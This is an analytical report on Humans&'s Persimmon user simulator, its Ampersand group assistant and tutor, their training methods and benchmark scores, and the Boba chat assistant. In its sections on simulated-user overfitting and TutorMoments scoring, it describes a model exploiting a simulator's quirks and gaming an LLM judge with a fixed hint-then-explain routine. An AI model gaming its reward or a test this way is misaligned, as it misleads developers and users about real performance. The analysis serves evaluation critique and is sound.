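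Newer measures are meant to capture behaviour that is harder to fake. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses an LLM judge to sort messages by purpose, such as reporting a bug or adding a task, and compares how often real and simulated users send each kind. It also compares how their feedback changes after the agent makes an error, and how much of the important information comes from the user rather than the agent. If real users supply 40 per cent of that information and simulated users supply 60 per cent, for example, the simulated odds that a given point comes from the user are 2.25 times the real odds. A simulator would need to follow the conversation to do well on these measures, but they still compare averages and depend on how the judge interprets the messages.

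### Other evidence on simulated people

Researchers outside the company have also tried the harder task of imitating particular individuals. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes one of the more encouraging attempts, in which researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as participants matched their own when they retook the survey. If someone repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, the model would have got 68 per cent right.

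*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a paper by Olivier Toubia of Columbia University and many colleagues, reports much weaker results. The researchers built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's response and the person's was about 0.2. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same language model given no personal information. They also tended towards stereotypes and were more rational than the people they represented.

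The two findings are compatible. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes for everybody will be right 80 per cent of the time without identifying anyone who says no. Correlation measures how well the model captures the differences between people, and a value of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. The Stanford agents also drew on two-hour interviews, which probably contain more information about a person than a questionnaire does.

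Persimmon doesn't need to reproduce a particular person to be useful in training, as long as its invented people are as varied as real ones. The Columbia results are still a warning, because stereotyped and overly rational people don't represent real colleagues well. The results are a stronger argument against using a simulator instead of asking people. A company that wanted to know how its 200 employees would react to a new policy would learn little from digital twins whose answers correlate with theirs at 0.2.

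### From no commercial release to a public API

In early October 2026, staff at Humans& said the company had no plans to release Persimmon commercially, citing ethical concerns and the risk of misuse. By 20 November it had added safety filters and opened two versions, Persimmon Pro and Persimmon Ultra, to customers through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

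Humans& didn't break its word, because it had said only that it had no plans for a release, which isn't a promise never to make one. But six or seven weeks is a short time to resolve an ethical concern, and the versions it opened included the one it had scored as nearly indistinguishable from a person. The company also had a commercial reason to open it, since other developers who train assistants are obvious customers for a good simulator.

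The realism that makes a simulator useful also makes it dangerous. A model that writes like an ordinary member of a group can be used for practice conversations with an assistant, or to pose as several neighbours in a local discussion and make an unpopular view look common. It could also be used to befriend someone for weeks before asking for money. Most people who misuse chat models have to put some effort into stopping them sounding like chat models, and Persimmon's developers have already done that work.

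Filters deal with only part of this. They can block requests for a bank password, but they are much less likely to block a complaint that the new bus lane is a waste of money, which is deceptive only if it comes from a fake neighbour. The harm depends on where the customer posts the message, which the filter can't detect. Providing access through an API also lets Humans& watch for suspicious patterns of use and cut a customer off. It would lose that control if it published the weights.

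One argument for opening access to Persimmon is that keeping it private would have prevented little deception. GPT-4.5 was already fooling people in 2025 with only a persona prompt, and anyone can download some of the simulators researchers have published. The argument is good for short, one-to-one deception but weaker for groups, where a convincing impostor has to keep track of several people at once and where Humans& presents its model as an advance.

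The concern also grows as simulators improve. In *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, Biddulph (2026) considers a hypothetical model, far more capable than Persimmon, that could do any mental work a given person could do, faster and more cheaply, with many copies running at once. Biddulph thinks it might be considerably safer than the AI systems people now expect, because it would share the aims of the person it imitated. But he also thinks it could be very harmful and destabilising, and that society should discuss carefully how to deploy it.

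## Ampersand, the model trained to work with groups

On 20 October 2026, Humans& released Ampersand v0.1, the assistant it needed Persimmon's simulated users for. The company made it by taking GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and training it further to work with groups.

SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* places GLM-5.3 in a line of models with about 744 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, which cost less to run because they use only some of their parameters for each token. They can also keep a million tokens in context, which is useful for a group that talks for months.

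Z.ai's main improvements to GLM-5.3 were in long coding tasks and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). SemiAnalysis says Z.ai also added a major round of post-training for agents. One of Z.ai's tests gives the model four hours for most tasks and up to eight for some. Humans& therefore started with a model prepared for much the same long, unattended work that Peng had criticised at Anthropic. Some of that training probably helps, since a group assistant also has to keep track of a goal for a long time. But a model that has learned to finish jobs alone may tend to take over the group's work.

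### A frontier lab that starts with someone else's model

Choosing GLM-5.3 looks sensible if the company's special skill is post-training. Humans& never claimed to have a better way of pretraining, and Z.ai had already done that work well, so Humans& could spend its money on simulated conversations instead. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, wrote in June that Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, had the best reputations among Chinese open-weight developers.

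The dates also suggest that the company can change its base model quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, only 67 days before Ampersand came out. Unless Humans& had early access, it must have developed most of its method on other models and then applied it to GLM-5.3. If so, the company can benefit from each better open model without paying for it.

Investors had described a more ambitious plan in January. Scale Venture Partners wrote of training "from the ground up", Felicis wrote that the company's goal required "new models", and TechCrunch reported that Humans& was designing a new architecture. Ampersand is a new model only in that its parameters differ from GLM-5.3's. Further training of this kind normally doesn't change the architecture. By comparison, about a year after its seed round, Thinking Machines released a large model it had trained from scratch, though it had raised four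 times as much money as Humans&.

Humans& started with GLM-5.3, which competitors can also download, so any lasting advantage has to come from the simulator, the training method and whatever the company learns from its users. If Z.ai stopped publishing new weights, Humans& could keep using the ones it already has, but it would need another supplier for newer models.

Saving money is the more convincing explanation for a version numbered 0.1, since spending most of a $480 million budget to reproduce something available for free would have been hard to justify. But the description "frontier lab" doesn't fit Ampersand very well, because most of its general ability comes from Z.ai. If later versions also start with other companies' models, Humans& will look more like a specialist in post-training than the frontier lab its investors described.

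### How the training works

Each training run begins with a goal. For example, five members of an amateur choir might want to give a concert within three months. The program sets up a group chat of Persimmon users, who might include a treasurer who hates spending money and a tenor who seldom answers messages. Ampersand joins them, and weeks or months of simulated time pass. The program then scores the outcome and updates the model for the next runs.

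Simulating the three months before the concert doesn't take three months, because the program can skip the time between messages. If the choir stops talking on Monday night and someone next writes on Thursday, the program can move the clock straight to Thursday. If each member sends ten messages a day, the simulated users would write 4,500 messages in 90 days. At 40 tokens a message and 100 tokens a second, that would take about half an hour, plus the time for Ampersand's own messages and any private reasoning. The whole conversation would be about 180,000 tokens, which fits in a context window of a million tokens.

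A simulator can easily move the clock forward three months, but making that time seem real is harder. In three real months, the treasurer might lose her job, or the tenor might settle an argument with the pianist over coffee and never mention it in the chat. People also forget what they agreed. The simulator has to invent such things and keep them consistent. Otherwise, the messages will have different dates but read like one long conversation.

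### Finding the messages that mattered

Three months of messages get a single score, so it is very hard to tell which messages helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a run scores 1 if the choir gives a concert and 0 if it doesn't, and five of eight runs end in a concert, for an average of 0.625. The simplest method gives every message Ampersand wrote in a successful run the same credit, 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, whether it was a reminder that saved the hall booking or a joke that nearly made the tenor leave.

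These mistakes cancel out over enough runs, because bad jokes turn up in failed runs too, but that can take a great many runs. If the reminder raised the chance of a concert from 60 to 65 per cent, a developer would need about 750 runs with it and 750 without it to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't luck. Ampersand might write hundreds of messages in each run.

One remedy is to train a second model, known as a critic, to predict the final score from the conversation so far. The credit for a message is then the change in that prediction:

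credit = predicted score after the message − predicted score before it

If the critic gave the concert a 50 per cent chance before the reminder and 70 per cent after it, the reminder would get a credit of 0.2. If the joke then lowered the chance to 55 per cent, it would get −0.15. Over a whole successful run, the changes, including those caused by other people's messages and by outside events, add up to the final score minus the first prediction, which is 0.5 here. The critic therefore divides the result among the messages instead of giving all of it to each one. However, a critic that predicts poorly will credit the wrong messages.

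Whether a critic is worth training depends on the task. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1,200 training runs to compare PPO, a method that trains a critic, with GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of attempts. GRPO caught up with larger batches, but it needed even larger ones for longer and more complex tasks. A critic was most useful when computing power was limited, because it reduced the number of attempts needed.

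On that evidence, a company with expensive three-month simulations and a modest number of chips should probably use a critic. But Wei and colleagues trained models to control simulated machines, solve mathematics problems and work in a computer terminal. A critic might do worse with groups, because a treasurer's reaction to a reminder is harder to predict than a terminal's response to a command.

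A developer can also reduce the effect of luck by rewinding the simulator to just before the reminder, then continuing the conversation 20 times with the reminder and 20 times without it. All 40 runs then share the same earlier events. Later events still vary, though, and repeating this for every message would take far too much computation.

### Smaller numbers and faster updates

All of these methods need a lot of simulated conversation, so Humans& also worked on producing it faster. Some chips, called samplers, run the current model to generate conversations, while others, called trainers, use the scores to update the model. The trainers must keep sending the new weights to the samplers. According to AI Engineer (2026), which organises a conference for AI developers, this transfer is fast when both groups of chips are in the same cluster, but then the developer can't easily use spare chips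 elsewhere.

The company's work includes a decode kernel for NVFP4. Decoding is when a model writes its reply one token at a time, and a kernel is a small program that runs on the chip. During decoding, chips often spend more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them, so storing each parameter in fewer bits, as NVFP4 does, can make the model faster.

NVFP4 is a number format that stores each value in four bits and adds one eight-bit scale for every block of 16 values, according to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. That averages 4.5 bits per parameter, compared with 16 in the format developers commonly use for training. The four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, the scale can be 0.005, so that 6 stands for 0.03. A weight of 0.012 is then rounded to 0.010, the closest value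 available.

Rounding this coarse could spoil the training. But LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) reports that the rewards of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose in much the same way with five lower-precision set-ups as with 16-bit numbers. NVFP4 also reduced the time spent generating attempts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, though, so the test is only a rough guide to a model 25 times as large.

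The other part is Weight Teleportation, which Humans& released as open source. It sends only the changes to the weights, in compressed form. For a 445 GB model, the company reports sending 2.65 GB (0.60 per cent) and pausing generation for about 0.22 seconds. The 445 GB size is consistent with a model as big as GLM-5.3 stored mostly in NVFP4, since 744 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each take up about 419 GB.

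A connection of 10 gigabits per second would need about six minutes to carry the full 445 GB, but about two seconds for 2.65 GB. Over 1,000 updates, the full transfers would take roughly 99 hours and the smaller ones 35 minutes. The pauses would add less than four minutes.

Little needs sending because each update changes most weights by less than the number format can record. For example, an update might move a weight from 0.020000 to 0.020001. Near 0.02, the usual 16-bit training format can only store values about 0.00012 apart, so a change this small has less than a 1 per cent chance of altering the stored number. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes add up. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) reports almost the same proportion in practice, with about 99 per cent of weights identical from one update to the next.

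The principle was not new, since Hugging Face published its method in May. Baseten, a company that runs models for others, does something similar for GLM-5.3. Its software compares the old and new files bit by bit and writes a 0 wherever they match. Nearly everything matches, so the result is mostly zeros, and in Baseten's test it compressed from 716.56 GiB to 1.55 GiB. That is about 0.2 per cent, a smaller proportion than Humans& reported, but Baseten's file seems to use eight-bit numbers and the updates may have differed in size. Humans& contributed a free, working tool with a very short pause.

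### Using Ampersand in a group

The usual software interface for a chat model is designed for one person and one assistant taking turns. To put such a model in a group chat, a developer has to combine everyone's messages, add the names by hand and decide when the model should reply.

A developer using Ampersand opens one session for each conversation. The choir's group chat would be one session, and the treasurer's private chat with the assistant would be another. Each message carries its sender's name, so the model can tell that the treasurer approved the budget and the tenor only joked about it. Ampersand also has tools for speaking and for staying quiet. A tool is an action that a model can request and the developer's software carries out. Because the model can choose silence by requesting a tool, training can reward that choice.

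Suppose Priya asks the choir on Friday evening whether anyone can collect the hall keys the next day. Ampersand has read that Tom is free on Saturday, because he mentioned it earlier in the week. It stays quiet, because suggesting Tom would put him on the spot in front of everyone, and Priya's question was for people who could go. Two minutes later Tom offers to go at ten, and Priya thanks him. Ampersand should stay quiet again rather than post a summary of the plan, which everybody has just read.

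If five people each spend five seconds reading a needless summary, the choir loses only 25 seconds. But ten such messages a day for three months would take up more than six hours of the members' time. Some members would also stop reading the assistant's messages, and might then miss an important one.

But if the hall's office closes at half past nine on Saturdays, Tom's plan would fail, and since nobody else seems to have noticed, Ampersand should say so at once. A simple rule, such as speaking only when mentioned by name, would keep it quiet in both cases.

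Ordinary training on single replies teaches this badly, for much the same reason it discourages questions. A rater choosing between a helpful-looking summary and no message will usually choose the summary. A score given at the end of three months can reflect the harm done by the clutter, provided the simulated users get tired of it as real people would.

A busy group costs the developer money even on days when Ampersand posts nothing, because the model has to process each new message to determine whether to reply.

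### The company's results

Humans& tested Ampersand against Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading public model, and other models in simulations lasting several months, and counted how many of their goals the users achieved. This measures what happened to the group, so it is much closer to what the company promised in January than a test of single replies would be.

The October results compare Ampersand with an earlier version of Claude Fable, so they can't show how Ampersand compares with Fable 5.2, the newest version. Lambert's article shows that Fable 5 was out by June, but Anthropic didn't release Fable 5.2 until November, after Ampersand's launch.

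A simulated test like this can also favour Ampersand. If Persimmon simulates the users, Ampersand has already trained with it extensively, while Fable has never encountered it. A fairer comparison would use a simulator new to both models. It would also include the original GLM-5.3 with the same tools and instructions, since the gap between GLM-5.3 and Ampersand is the best measure of what Humans& added.

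Ampersand scored lower than Fable on the Teamwork test, an awkward result for a company that trains models specifically for teamwork. Fable may be more capable in general, which helps on almost any test. Practice with Persimmon may also have taught Ampersand skills that the Teamwork test doesn't measure. Humans& deserves some credit for publishing the result.

The company also admits that Ampersand coaches people who don't want coaching. Its training could easily cause this, because it rewards the model when people reach their goals, which favors reminding them, encouraging them and breaking their work into steps. If the simulated treasurer does a little more after each nudge, the model learns to nudge. But a real treasurer may have decided that the choir is her hobby and doesn't need managing.

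Suppose each unwanted reminder has a 3 per cent chance of making a real person mute the assistant. After 30 reminders, about 60 per cent of people would have muted it. If the simulated users never mute anything, training doesn't penalize the model for sending too many reminders, and its test score goes up even though the product gets worse.

### From simulated users to real ones

Unwanted coaching may be overfitting, in which a model learns its simulator's quirks. Persimmon users may also give in after the third polite request, or always answer a question that offers two choices. Ampersand could learn to exploit either habit without anyone at Humans& noticing.

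Testing with the same simulator won't reveal this, even if the developers use new characters and goals, because the new characters will share the old quirks. Suppose assistant A helps simulated groups reach 70 per cent of their goals and assistant B helps them reach 60 per cent, but with real groups A manages 50 per cent and B manages 55. A developer who looked only at the simulations would release A, even though B works better with real groups.

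Humans& has tried to make its simulated users realistic. Persimmon Ultra's score on the Multi-User Turing Test offers some protection against overfitting, because a simulator with glaring faults would probably do badly. But the test lasts only eight turns, and a simulated user's habit of giving in after the third reminder might take weeks to appear. The test also measures whether simulated users sound human, while overfitting depends on whether they react to the assistant as people would. For example, a person and a simulator can both write "ok, will do" and then behave quite differently.

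In outside research, CollabLLM trained its assistant with a crude simulated user, and real people still preferred it to the original model, so a simulator doesn't have to be perfect for the training to help. But in the customer service study by Zhou and colleagues, agents succeeded noticeably more often with simulated customers than with people. Stanford HAI, whose researchers simulated more than 1,000 real individuals, cautions that people can't yet rely on such systems. Most likely, some of Ampersand's skill will carry over to real groups, but less than the simulations suggest.

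Testing Ampersand with a second simulator, built by other people from different data, would be an easy partial check. If its results held up with the OdysSim model as well as with Persimmon, they would be less likely to depend on one simulator's quirks. But the two simulators might share faults, because language models tend to be too polite and too cooperative in similar ways.

Only a trial with people can settle the matter. It would have to assign whole groups at random, because members of the same group would affect each other if they used different assistants in one chat. One set of groups would use Ampersand, a second GLM-5.3 with the same tools, a third Fable, and a fourth no assistant. Each group would write down its goals at the start, and someone who didn't know which assistant it had used would judge whether it met them. The researchers would need to count groups that muted or removed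 the assistant, because leaving them out would hide the most annoying behaviour.

If groups without Ampersand reached 50 per cent of their main goals and groups with it reached 70 per cent, a trial would need about 90 groups in each set to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Four sets of 90 five-person groups come to 1,800 people. Paying each person $200 would cost $360,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the seed round. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 50 to 60 per cent, would take about 385 groups in each set.

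The greater obstacle is time. The trial would take three months, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only about two months apart, so Humans& might well have moved to a newer base model by the time the results came in. The trial would still be worth doing, because it would show how far Humans& could trust Persimmon's predictions. If the simulated groups had ranked the four arrangements in the same order as the real groups, Humans& could trust its simulations of the next version more.

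## Ampersand Tutor and its test results

On 30 October 2026, ten days after releasing Ampersand, Humans& announced Ampersand Tutor, a version trained to teach. Tutoring is a hard test of the company's argument that developers train models to please people in the moment. A pupil stuck on a fractions problem usually wants the answer, and a tutor that gives it will get a good rating even though the pupil hasn't got any better at fractions.

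The best-known evidence of harm comes from a trial at a high school in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chat interface did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A third group used a version with instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints and withhold answers. They did 127 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but about as well as them on the exam.

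The instructions therefore prevented the harm but produced no clear gain in learning. The practice scores would have been a misleading measure of learning, since both AI groups did much better while they had help.

### A simulated pupil that can learn

Humans& trained Ampersand Tutor with a version of Persimmon that it had designed to learn as people do. An ordinary simulated user would be a poor pupil, because a language model playing a nine-year-old already knows that four quarters make a whole. It can only pretend to be confused, and it tends to stop after the first decent explanation. Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe this problem in *When Help is Unhelpful*, where their simulated pupils learned unnaturally well even when given a record of the real pupils' misconceptions.

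Almost any explanation would work for a tutor trained with such a pupil. With a more realistic simulated pupil, the training program can better score how much a tutor teaches. Suppose the pupil has a 40 per cent chance of solving a new fractions problem alone. Tutor A gives the answer to tonight's homework, and the chance stays at 40 per cent. Tutor B asks the pupil to draw the fractions first, and the chance rises to 55 per cent. The homework is correct in both cases, so only a later test without the tutor shows that Tutor B taught more.

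The tutor could still overfit to the simulated pupil. If that pupil benefits more from being questioned than real children do, the tutor will learn to ask too many questions.

### How TutorMoments works

Humans& reported Ampersand Tutor's results on TutorMoments, a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors help at the right time. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released a preview of the benchmark in August 2026 with researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Alexis Ross, the second author of the benchmark's paper, was also an early researcher at Humans&, which makes the benchmark less independent of the company than it first appears. Her role does not suggest misconduct, because the paper lists her under MIT and Ai2 published the data and code for anyone to use.

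The preview contains transcripts of 462 real tutoring sessions, nearly all in mathematics, with 198 American pupils aged roughly 7 to 13. Most of the pupils attended schools with many low-income families. Trained volunteers and college students tutored them one to one online for about 54 minutes at a time. Zhang and colleagues then paid 27 experienced teachers to mark the moments when a tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and asking for harder thinking.

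The benchmark's term for the first choice is scaffolding. A tutor might break a problem into steps or, in an example from Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), ask a pupil to picture a pizza cut into four pieces. The second choice is pushing for rigor, for example by asking the pupil to explain a correct answer or try a harder problem alone. Tutors can also over-scaffold. In one session, a pupil said they didn't need help with a new problem, but the tutor walked them through every step.

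The test uses 520 of these moments, half of which called for scaffolding and half for rigor according to most of the teachers who judged them. It proceeds as follows:

1. The program stops a real transcript at the moment of choice and gives everything up to that point to the AI tutor.
2. The AI tutor writes three messages. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the pupil, replies to the first two. It has a description of the real pupil's mood, habits and mistakes, and can read the rest of the original session.
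3. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, describes what the tutor did in the same form as the teachers' notes. It then splits the description into single actions and decides whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded.

The scores are simple proportions:

- appropriate scaffolding, *S* = scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded without overdoing it ÷ all scaffolding moments
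- appropriate rigor, *R* = rigor moments in which the tutor pushed for rigor without over-scaffolding ÷ all rigor moments
- overall score = (*S* + *R*) ÷ 2

Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, the benchmark's own page, ranks models by this overall score. The human tutors scored only 0.32, an unfair measure of their ability because the teachers had looked for moments that a tutor could have handled better.

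TutorMoments also partly addresses the concern that Ampersand models might do well only with Persimmon's simulated users. It uses real sessions, teachers decided what each moment required, and another company's model plays the pupil. But the simulated pupil sends only two messages, so the test has little chance to expose a model's bad habits.

### The scores with and without instructions

The researchers test each model with two prompts. The plain prompt tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. With that prompt, Humans& reported an overall score of 0.754 for Ampersand Tutor and 0.500 for GLM-5.3, Ampersand's base model. The difference is about 132 of the 520 moments, far too many to be luck. Since *S* can't exceed 1, Ampersand Tutor must also have pushed for rigor in at least 51 per cent of the moments that called for it. The best of the seven models in the original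 paper did so in 22 per cent.

The evaluation-aware prompt explains the trade-off that the test rewards. With this prompt, Ampersand Tutor scored 0.919 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.926, a difference of about four moments, which is effectively a tie.

The table compares Ampersand Tutor's overall scores with those of the seven models Zhang and colleagues tested, calculated from their separate results for scaffolding and rigor.

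| Tutor | Plain prompt | Evaluation-aware prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampersand Tutor | 0.754 | 0.919 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.475 | 0.804 | 0.329 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | 0.766 | 0.325 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.412 | 0.845 | 0.433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.329 | 0.812 | 0.483 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.287 | 0.602 | 0.315 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.158 | 0.652 | 0.494 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.102 | 0.571 | 0.469 |

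Fuller instructions raised the score of every other model in the table by at least 0.315, which is more than Ampersand Tutor's 0.254 lead over GLM-5.3 under the plain prompt. Much of Ampersand Tutor's advantage may therefore come from doing without instructions what other models do when told. GLM-5.3's score with the fuller instructions would help test this. If it reached 0.85, the training by Humans& would add only about 0.07 for a developer who could write a good prompt.

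Good behaviour without instructions is still useful. A pupil who opens a chat window is likely to type something like "can you tutor me?" and won't add instructions about over-scaffolding. The evaluation-aware prompt also comes close to revealing what the test measures, so the plain prompt is a better test of the model's own judgement. But when a school buys tutoring software, the developer has already written the instructions. Humans& would be competing for that sale with GPT-6 Astra and a good prompt, and on this test it has no advantage.

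Training might hold up better than instructions over a full session, when hundreds of later messages can weaken a prompt's effect. Zhang and colleagues also note that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Three messages from the tutor are too few to test either point.

Staff at Humans& credit the learner model for the gain. They may be right, but the comparison with GLM-5.3 doesn't isolate the learner model's contribution, because Ampersand Tutor also had the general training for groups and practice at tutoring. To test the claim, the company would need to train a second tutor in the same way, with ordinary Persimmon users as its pupils. Running Ampersand v0.1 on the benchmark would be an easier but rougher check that would separate the effect of the tutoring work from that of the earlier training.

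### Weaknesses in the scoring

In held-out sessions with human tutors, the judge detected 90 per cent of the scaffolding that teachers had described but only 55 per cent of the pushes for rigor. At that rate, a tutor that pushed for rigor every time would score only about 0.55 on *R*. Ampersand Tutor's score of 0.919 requires an *R* of at least 0.838, so its pushes were evidently easier for the judge to detect than those of the human tutors.

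The obvious candidate is a request to explain an answer. Under the evaluation-aware prompt, most of the models in the original paper asked for explanations about three to five times as often as the human tutors did. The human tutors were more likely to let the pupil work alone, which can be excellent teaching but gives a judge little text to assess.

A tutor could also score well by always giving a small hint and then asking for an explanation, because the benchmark doesn't penalise doing both in one replay. This routine might satisfy most moments of either kind without the tutor working out what the pupil needed. It would lose points only where the judge thought the hint was excessive.

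Zhang and colleagues guard against this by measuring how much a tutor's mix of moves changes between the two kinds of moment:

D(S‖R) = Σ *p*ₛ(*a*) × log(*p*ₛ(*a*) ÷ *p*ᵣ(*a*))

Here *p*ₛ(*a*) is the share of the tutor's moves in scaffolding moments that are of type *a*, and *p*ᵣ(*a*) is the same share in rigor moments. The result is zero if the two mixes are identical. If requests for explanation made up 20 per cent of moves in scaffolding moments and 40 per cent in rigor moments, and all other moves counted as one type, the result would be about 0.09 using natural logarithms.

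The fuller instructions doubled Claude Opus 4.8's overall score but raised its divergence only from 0.173 to 0.181. The model changed how it taught in both situations without becoming much better at telling them apart. Ampersand Tutor's divergence under both prompts would be better evidence of its judgement than another hundredth on its overall score.

### Evidence from real pupils

Ai2 cautions that the benchmark measures what a tutor does and can't show whether a real pupil learned. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether pupils learn more from tutors that score well on it. The Turkish trial gives reason to doubt that they do, because telling GPT-4 to withhold answers prevented the harm but did not raise exam marks above those of pupils without AI.

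Two of the more encouraging trials kept a human tutor in charge. The 74, an education news site, reported on a trial with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15, in which Google's LearnLM drafted replies and expert tutors checked them. Pupils taught this way later solved about 66 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for pupils who had only human tutors. In the other trial, the assistant Tutor CoPilot advised human tutors while they taught. According to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, pupils mastered more mathematics topics, and those with weaker or less experienced tutors benefited most.

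Neither trial shows what an AI tutor achieves alone. Bastani's later research addresses that question more directly. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (2026) reports that AI tutoring can improve learning when it copies the practices of effective human teachers. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) repeats a common warning that AI tutors can backfire if pupils rely on them too much.

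Susanna Loeb, a Stanford professor and co-author of TutorMoments, told Edtech Insiders that discussions of AI tutoring often confuse homework help with high-impact tutoring, in which a tutor gets to know a pupil and plans over a long period. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from NSSA, a Stanford tutoring programme, reserves the term "high-impact tutoring" for live teaching led by people and says AI-led software lacks comparable evidence. Ampersand Tutor's scores come from isolated moments, so they don't measure whether it could get to know a pupil and plan over a long period.

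### What a classroom trial would have to measure

The main result would have to come from an exam taken without AI, as in the Turkish trial. Pupils should sit a second exam a month or two later, because by then they will have forgotten some of what they appeared to learn from tutoring. Both exams should include unfamiliar problems, since a pupil can memorise a procedure without understanding it.

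Comparing Ampersand Tutor only with no tutor would not show whether prompting alone could match its specialised training. The trial would also need a group using GLM-5.3 with the evaluation-aware prompt, and preferably another using GPT-6 Astra with the same prompt. If all three tutors produced similar exam results, schools would have little reason to pay extra for the specialised training.

Researchers would have to include pupils who gave up on a tutor in the results, as they would with groups that mute Ampersand. Suppose Ampersand Tutor raises exam marks by 10 points for pupils who keep using it, but 60 per cent soon go back to a chatbot that gives answers. If those pupils gain nothing, the average gain across all pupils is 4 points. A less demanding tutor that adds 5 points and keeps 90 per cent of its pupils would do slightly better, with an average gain of 4.5 points.

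A plausible benefit is small, so a trial would also need to be large. Detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, would take roughly 390 pupils in each group. Schools may prefer to give everyone in a class the same tutor, so that pupils can't share. Each group would then need about 1,330 pupils, or 53 classes of 25, if a tenth of the variation in marks were between classes.

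## Boba, the assistant for personal and group chats

On 22 October 2026, two days after releasing Ampersand, Humans& put the model into a consumer product called Boba, an assistant that people text as they would a friend, alone or in a group chat. It can set reminders, send invitations, use email and research things on the web, and it makes bookings once someone has approved them.

### Planning a trip for five

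These errands are fairly easy to do for one person. If Ana wants a weekend away, an assistant needs to know her dates and budget and get her approval before it pays. Suppose instead she adds Boba to a chat with Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella and asks it to find them a weekend in the next two months.

If each friend has a 60 per cent chance of being free on any given weekend, Ana is almost certain to be free on at least one of the eight. The chance that at least one weekend suits all five friends is only about 48 per cent, though the chance that one suits at least four is 96 per cent. Boba will therefore often have to leave someone out or ask someone to change their plans.

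Choosing a destination can be even harder. Ana and Ben rank the lake first, then the city, then the hills. Chloe and Dev rank the city first, then the hills, then the lake. Ella ranks the hills first, then the lake, then the city. In head-to-head votes, the lake beats the city three to two, the city beats the hills four to one, and the hills beat the lake three to two. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle.

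If Boba asks the group to choose between the lake and the city, and then between the winner and the hills, they will go to the hills. If it starts with the hills and the lake, they will go to the city. Boba would in effect be choosing the destination, perhaps without anyone noticing. Chorus, a competitor, advertises in *The personal assistant* that its assistant "settles the poll", but a poll can't settle this choice because the result depends on the order of the votes. Boba would do better to find out how strongly people feel, since Ella may hate cities and Ben may not care much.

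Chloe then texts Boba privately that she can't spend more than $300. If Ana and Ben have already said that money is no problem, and Boba tells the group that somebody has a limit, Dev will know it is either Chloe or Ella. Boba could more safely ask all five privately for their limits and search within the lowest. But Ana may still ask why Boba skipped the nice hotel by the water, and Boba would have to avoid the subject without lying. Mireshghallah's study of secrets suggests that a model can easily get this wrong.

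Memory creates a similar problem. Dev may have told Boba in a private chat that he has stopped drinking. Using that in the group could keep his friends from planning a wine tour, but it could also reveal something he hasn't told them. In ChatGPT's group chats, each person's settings and memory stay private, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Introduces Group Chats While Perplexity Debuts Comet on Android*. This protects privacy better, but the assistant then has to ask about things it already knows.

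Finally, Boba needs approval to book. Suppose Ana approves a nonrefundable house booking for $1,500, or $300 each. If Ella then drops out, the price rises to $375 each, which is more than Chloe can pay. If Chloe drops out too, the other three owe $500 each. Boba should therefore get approval from everyone who will have to pay before it makes a group booking.

Boba also needs limits on whose email it can use. Tidy, an assistant for iMessage groups, turns some apps off in group chats because, as its makers explain in hunted.space's *Share personal assistant w/ friends in iMessage group chats*, "we don't want other people to write emails for you". Without a similar restriction, one person in a group chat could ask Boba to send a message from another person's account.

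A trip like this can easily take several hundred messages. According to Simplify's profile of Humans&, Persimmon, the company's user simulator, scored 60.7 per cent for coherence over 80 turns, compared with 98.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If simulated friends often lose track of their own plans, Boba's model may have had little realistic training for the later stages of a trip.

### Compared with the January plan

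| January 2026 | Boba |
|---|---|
| First product early in 2026 | Released on 22 October |
| Customers from a family to a company of 10,000 | A consumer assistant for individuals and groups |
| Possible replacement for Slack, Google Docs or Notion | Joins people's group chats |
| Gathers each person's views and suggests compromises | Mediation is not among its listed functions |
| Online research and routine tasks | Web research, reminders, invitations and bookings |

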